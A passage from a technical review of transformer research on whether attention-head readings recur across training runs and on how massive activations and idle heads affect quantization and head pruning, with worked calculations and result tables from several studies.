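The pieces do not yet account for the model exactly. The intact model's loss of 2.71 rose to 2.84 when Braun and colleagues weakened unnecessary pieces at random, and to 3.02 when they kept only pieces with $g$ above 0.5. An adversary moved the output by 0.83 nats with 20 optimization steps and by 25 nats with 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable, but the result means that some combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces still affect the output a great deal. Connections between pieces in different layers also pass through the residual stream, so similar interference is expected there, according to Transformer Circuits Thread. Like the labelling of singular vectors, the method requires text as well as weights.

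### Does a reading carry over to another training run?

A head's number identifies it only within its own model, since swapping two heads in a layer along with their weights leaves the model unchanged. A head with the same behaviour might still recur in other models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 model designs, with 2 to 12 layers, from different random starting weights. They trained most designs 50 times and the 12-layer ones 5 times. They compared each head with the heads in the same layer of every other run of that design, using the cosine similarity of their attention maps over 100 prompts. A head's stability is its highest similarity in each other run, averaged over those runs.

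Middle layers were the least stable. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. Training with AdamW instead of Adam made the heads of deeper models considerably more stable and left perplexity almost unchanged.

They also measured how common a head's pattern is within its layer by averaging its similarity to the layer's other heads. Heads in the middle layers were the most distinctive, while those in early and late layers were more alike. If all the heads in a layer had the same attention map, each would have a perfect match in another run, whatever it did with the attended tokens. Some of the stability of early and late layers may therefore be redundancy. Comparing each head's best match in another run with its best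 match in its own layer would help distinguish stability from redundancy.

Cosine similarity also depends on prompt length. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly and another that sends everything to the first token. Over $T$ tokens, the similarity of their maps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\frac1i},$$

or 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. At least part of that decline could come from the measure, and a score of 0.70 on short prompts could describe two quite different heads.

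Heads with matching attention maps can still have different OV matrices, so these results do not show whether a vocabulary reading carries over to another model. Other evidence suggests that it sometimes does. Elhelo and Geva found that the highest score for a given relation was similar across models from different developers. Dar and colleagues projected the weights of two BERT models trained from different random starts onto their shared vocabulary, and each layer of one aligned well with the same layer of the other. They also used the vocabulary to connect a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews to a model without that fine-tuning. In 30% of cases, the combination reached 70% accuracy without further training, compared with 50% for guessing. If one model has a middle or late head that maps countries to capitals, a new model is therefore likely to have one too, but researchers have to identify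 it again.

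## How should pruning and quantization use these findings?

Massive activations make a model hard to quantize, and inactive heads are obvious candidates for pruning. Engineers have developed methods based on both findings, but removing heads, like removing layers, can lower arithmetic scores far more than multiple-choice scores.

### How one activation spoils a quantized vector

Quantization replaces each number with a whole multiple of a step size $\Delta$. With 8 bits and a range centred on zero, the multiples run from −127 to 127, so the largest number in a vector $x$ sets the step for all the others:

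$$\Delta=\frac{\max_j|x_j|}{127},\qquad \hat x_j=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\Delta}\right).$$

| Vector | Step | Vector after 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, −1.3, 0.2, 1.9) | 0.015 | (0.598, −1.302, 0.194, 1.9) |
| (0.6, −1.3, 0.2, 1,510) | 11.9 | (0, 0, 0, 1,510) |

*SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 1,510 among the 11,008 numbers that enter a down-projection of LLaMA2-7B for a single token. The paper's figures imply that the others have a root mean square of about 0.55. At a quantization step of 11.9, every number smaller than 5.9 in magnitude rounds to zero.

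If each token has its own quantization scale, only spike tokens lose detail. If a whole text shares one scale, which suits the hardware better, a single spike token can wipe out the values of every other token. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* notes that stored keys and values have the same problem when they share a scale.

### Precision, scaling and rotation

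The most direct remedy is to keep outliers out of the 8-bit format. LLM.int8(), a method from 2022, stores about 0.1% of channels in 16 bits and the rest in 8, as Chavan, Lele and colleagues explain in *S²D* (2026). In the example, this would give the three ordinary numbers a step of 0.010. But the program has to separate the channels as it runs and multiply them in two formats, which requires specialised code.

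SmoothQuant instead moves scale from the activations into the weights. For any diagonal matrix $S$ with no zeros on its diagonal,

$$XW=(XS)(S^{-1}W).$$

Suppose one channel has values around 60 in every token and the other channels have values around 1. An entry of 1/8 in $S$ reduces that channel's values to around 7.5 and multiplies the matching row of $W$ by 8. Both the activation matrix and $W$ are then fairly easy to quantize.

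Scaling works much less well for a massive activation. Reducing an activation from 1,510 to 5 would multiply a row of weights by about 300, so if typical weights are 0.02, that row would grow to about 6. Each output's weights usually share a quantization step, which would then be 0.047, so the other weights would round to zero.

Rotation avoids this by spreading the outlier over all channels. It uses the same identity but replaces $S$ with an orthogonal matrix, often a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all $\pm1/\sqrt d$. The value of 1,510 becomes $\pm1510/\sqrt{11008}=\pm14.4$ in every channel, so the channels form two clusters, about half near 14.4 and half near −14.4, with nothing in between. If each cluster is 4 wide, the 16 levels of a 4-bit format must cover a range of 32.8, so the step is 2.2.

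Gim and colleagues remove the gap by flipping channel signs so that the outlier adds +14.4 to every channel. A format whose range need not be centred on zero can then cover only the single cluster, with a step of 0.27. Adding the flips to QuaRot, a rotation method that needs no training, lowered LLaMA3-70B's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.16 to 5.88. Both versions used the same kind of uncentred range, so the improvement comes from the flips.

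### Replacing spikes, or training them away

Since a spike token's normalised vector is nearly the same in every text, a program can store its effects instead of computing them. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) set the spike token's activations to zero just before the down-projection that would create the spike, then insert stored key and value vectors for that token in later layers. Other tokens can still use it as an attention sink, but no large number enters the quantized computation. The method matches the best methods that use a single quantization step size for a whole tensor.

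Training can also limit outliers. A linear layer can lengthen a vector by at most its largest singular value, so Chavan and colleagues penalise large singular values during fine-tuning:

$$\frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_i\sigma_i^3.$$

Ordinary weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same percentage. This penalty shrinks a singular value of 10 by ten times the percentage it shrinks a singular value of 1. The method applies the penalty only in layers where three or fewer singular components produce at least 95% of the largest activation, and only to those components.

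They fine-tuned SigLIP2, an image model, on ImageNet with and without the penalty. Before quantization, both versions had 85.0% accuracy. With weights and activations quantized to 4 bits by the best of three methods, accuracy was 73.0% with the penalty and 65.6% without. With the other two methods, the penalty improved 4-bit accuracy by at most four points.

The evidence for language models is weaker. In a model that combines SigLIP2 with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, the penalty raised the 4-bit score on GQA, a test of questions about images, from 35.3 to 40.1. But it also raised the unquantized score from 47.6 to 55.4, so quantization lowered the score by 15.3 points with the penalty and 12.3 without it. The experiments include no text-only language model. In text-only models, massive activations come from the product of two projections in an early feed-forward block, so a penalty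 on each matrix separately may not have the same effect.

Developers who train from scratch have more options, including gated attention. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) penalised outlier activations throughout pretraining. Its 1-billion-parameter model, with 4-bit weights and activations, was competitive with a 16-bit baseline after training on 20 billion tokens. *BitNet a4.8* (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. The model's blocks take 4-bit inputs but still keep intermediate values in 8 bits.

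### Which weights to prune

The simplest pruning score, a weight's absolute value, ignores the activation that the weight multiplies. If weight $w_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, deleting it changes that output by $w_{ij}x_{tj}$ at token $t$. Over a set of calibration tokens, the size of the change is

$$\sqrt{\sum_t (w_{ij}x_{tj})^2}=|w_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2 ,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$. This is the score used by Wanda, a widely used pruning method.

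Suppose that one of 100 calibration tokens has an activation of 1,510 in one channel, and that all other activations are around 0.55. The norm is then about 1,510 for that channel and 5.5 for the others. Wanda multiplies a weight's magnitude by the norm of its input channel, so a weight of 0.01 applied to the outlier channel scores 15.1, while a weight of 1 applied to an ordinary channel scores 5.5. If one of the two had to be removed, magnitude pruning would remove the first and Wanda would remove the second. A single spike token in the calibration text is therefore enough for Wanda to keep the weights that depend on it.

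The pruning method FLAP uses the channel's variance instead of the norm. A channel that is large but constant adds a constant to the output, so its weights can be removed and replaced with a bias.

Summing these scores over whole heads makes them less informative. All the heads in a layer read the same input, so the scores multiply every head's query, key and value weights for an outlier channel by the same norm. Only the inputs to the output projection differ between heads.

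### Three ways to prune heads

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranks heads by their average attention to BOS and removes those with the highest scores, except in the first and last layers. Removing 12.5% of the heads, without retraining, had these effects:

| Model | Average of eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
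| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49.1% → 44.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |

After its heads were pruned by sink score, Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on word problems but only 0.6 points on multiple choice. The sink scores come from one decoding step on MMLU questions, and a head that is idle there may be active when the model calculates. Models pruned by sink score still solved more word problems than models pruned by magnitude or by a Wanda-style score.

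Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, choose heads by their position. In the top eight of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, they delete the query and key matrices. Each token in those layers then receives only its own value vector, multiplied by a factor $\alpha$:

$$h' = h+\alpha\,\tilde h\,W_VW_O .$$

The factor $\alpha$ matters because a token's own value vector can be much longer than a head's normal output, especially in a sink head. Liu and Liu try 11 values of $\alpha$ in each layer, from the top layer down, and keep the one with the lowest perplexity. The chosen values, in that order, were 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0 and 0, so the model did best with no attention output in three of the eight layers.

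| Llama-3.1-8B | Six multiple-choice tests | Five generation tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 65.6% | 43.1% | 49.7% |
| Pruned, $\alpha=1$ | 60.4% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Pruned, $\alpha$ chosen by search | 64.0% | 31.1% | 36.2% |

Without rescaling, the model could barely generate a correct answer, although its multiple-choice average fell by only about five points. Even with rescaling, scores on two code-completion tests with long inputs fell from 68.7 to 14.5 and from 62.2 to 25.2.

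The third method, *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, uses no text at all. It computes the norm $r$ of each row of a layer's query, key and value matrices (and of each column of the output matrix), and gives a head credit for

$$\max(0,\;r-\mu-2\sigma),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the norms in that matrix. Heads with the lowest totals go first. All heads without an unusually large norm score zero, so the method cannot rank them against each other.

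On OPT-6.7B, an older model, the pruning method gave lower perplexity than its rivals at every ratio tested, with 18.5 after removing 12.5% of heads and 27.9 after removing 25%. On LLaMA-3-8B it did worse than a score that uses gradients, with perplexities of 20.4 and 41.4 compared with 11.1 and 17.7. With half the heads removed, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations lowered perplexity on LLaMA-3-8B from 7,227 to 283 but raised it on Mistral-7B from 1,072 to 2,479. Choosing a good threshold therefore requires testing on text, which weakens the claim that the method needs no data. The tests covered perplexity and three classification tasks, but not generation.

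### The same ratio does not ensure a fair comparison

The sink-score study and the rescaling study each removed 25% of the attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B without retraining. Both used six of the same multiple-choice tests, with the same settings, and the intact model averaged about 66% in each study.

| Method | Study | Average after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Sink score | *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* | 60.8% |
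| Top layers, rescaled | Liu and Liu | 64.0% |
| Wanda-style head score | *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* | 54.9% |
| Wanda-style head score | Liu and Liu | 58.0% |
| Weight magnitude | *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* | 38.2% |
| Weight magnitude | Liu and Liu | 62.1% |

Magnitude pruning did far worse than the Wanda-style score in one study and better in the other. Liu and Liu tuned which layers each baseline could prune, so a baseline's result depends heavily on its implementation. It is therefore unclear whether activation-aware scores help when pruning whole heads, although the argument for them is sound for single weights.

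Rescaling also has an advantage in the table because it keeps many of the value and output weights. It removed 3.3% of the parameters, while completely removing a quarter of the heads removes 4.8%. When Liu and Liu also pruned feed-forward weights to reach 4.8%, the generation average was 29.1%, still well above the best baseline's 20.6%. The generation results for sink scores on Llama-3.1-8B cover only the 12.5% ratio, so the two methods cannot be compared on generation at 25%.

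### Shared keys, and zeros that save no time

Grouped-query attention limits what pruning individual heads can save, because a group's keys and values must stay until all its query heads are gone. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting one query head removes about 1.05 million weights, while deleting a whole group of four removes 5.24 million, along with an eighth of the layer's stored keys and values. Deleting whole groups also keeps the remaining groups the same size, which standard attention code expects.

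*Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) therefore removes attention heads in groups, each consisting of a key/value head and all its query heads, starting with the groups whose removal raises perplexity least. The method also prunes the feed-forward blocks and refits their remaining weights by least squares, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of methods that only delete. With half of Qwen3-14B's parameters removed, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.6 to 18.2, the lowest of the six methods tested. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.3% to 23.8%, which is no better than guessing. The paper reports no generation tests.

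Most experiments only set a head's weights to zero. Multiplying by zero takes a processor as long as multiplying by any other number, so the model runs no faster unless the head's rows and columns are removed from the matrices. With half of all heads zeroed, *Magnitude Profile Pruning* measured anything from a slight slowdown to a 3.5% speedup, although the attention computation should in theory have halved. Zeros scattered through a matrix don't speed up the model either, because graphics processors and their software are built for dense matrices.

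Skipping the computation saves time, mostly on long texts. Liu and Liu cut the processing time for 65,536 tokens by 16.7%, from 5.45 to 4.54 seconds, but for 1,024 tokens by only about 4%. Attention contains too few of a model's parameters for head pruning to shrink the model much. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 12.5% of all parameters from attention alone meant deleting 23 of 34 attention blocks, and perplexity rose to 2.5 million. Removing four whole layers to meet the same target gave a perplexity of 20.0, though removing layers also harms generation.

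### Removing part of a head

A head that a model needs may still have directions it can do without. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, split each head's QK matrix into singular components, which they call modes. Mode $i$, with singular value $\sigma_i$ and singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$, adds $\sigma_i(\tilde h_s u_i)(\tilde h_t v_i)$ to the score between query token $s$ and key token $t$. If all the keys have the same component along $v_i$, the mode adds the same amount to every score for that query, and the softmax cancels it. They therefore rank modes by

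$$I_i=\sigma_i\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde h u_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde h v_i)},$$

with the variances taken across tokens, and delete those with the lowest scores.

Keeping an average of 29 of the 64 modes per head in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a BERT-like model, lowered its score on SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding answers in a passage, only from 83.0 to 82.9. Variance was an important part of the ranking. In another group of layers, on questions about news articles, ranking by singular value alone kept about ten more modes per head but scored 20.7, compared with 59.8 when the ranking included variance.

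However, the formula also gives a score of zero to a mode whose query side is constant, so the ranking would delete such a mode first, even though the softmax does not cancel it. Suppose every query has a component of 2, the first token's key has 3, the other keys have 0, and $\sigma_i=1$. The mode adds 6 to the first token's attention score for every query, which is one way to form an attention sink.

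Sanyal and colleagues report that the most removable modes lie in early to middle layers for sentiment, image classification and text generation, but in late layers for finding answers in a passage and for labelling every pixel of an image. They suggest that tasks which depend on individual words or pixels need more detail in the earlier layers. But the two groups of tasks also used different models, which could explain the difference.

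The experiments compare layers at the same cutoff, which can remove very different numbers of modes from each. In ViT-B, an image model, truncating layers 6 to 8 saved 0.76% of the computation and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Truncating layers 0 to 2 saved 2.47% and lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, a smaller loss per unit of computation saved. The result for Llama-2-7B is more convincing because the gap is large. Truncating layers 8 to 11 raised perplexity from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating layers 4 to 7 raised it to 8.11.

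Even in layers 8 to 11, the overlap between written answers to TruthfulQA and the reference answers fell from a score of 0.536 to 0.495. Sanyal and colleagues present the method as a way to analyse models, since on its own it saves only about 1% of the computation at the mildest cutoff, and only if the attention code can run heads with fewer dimensions. They do not cover grouped-query attention, in which the query heads in a group share stored keys. The method would give each query head its own key matrix, which would prevent this sharing.
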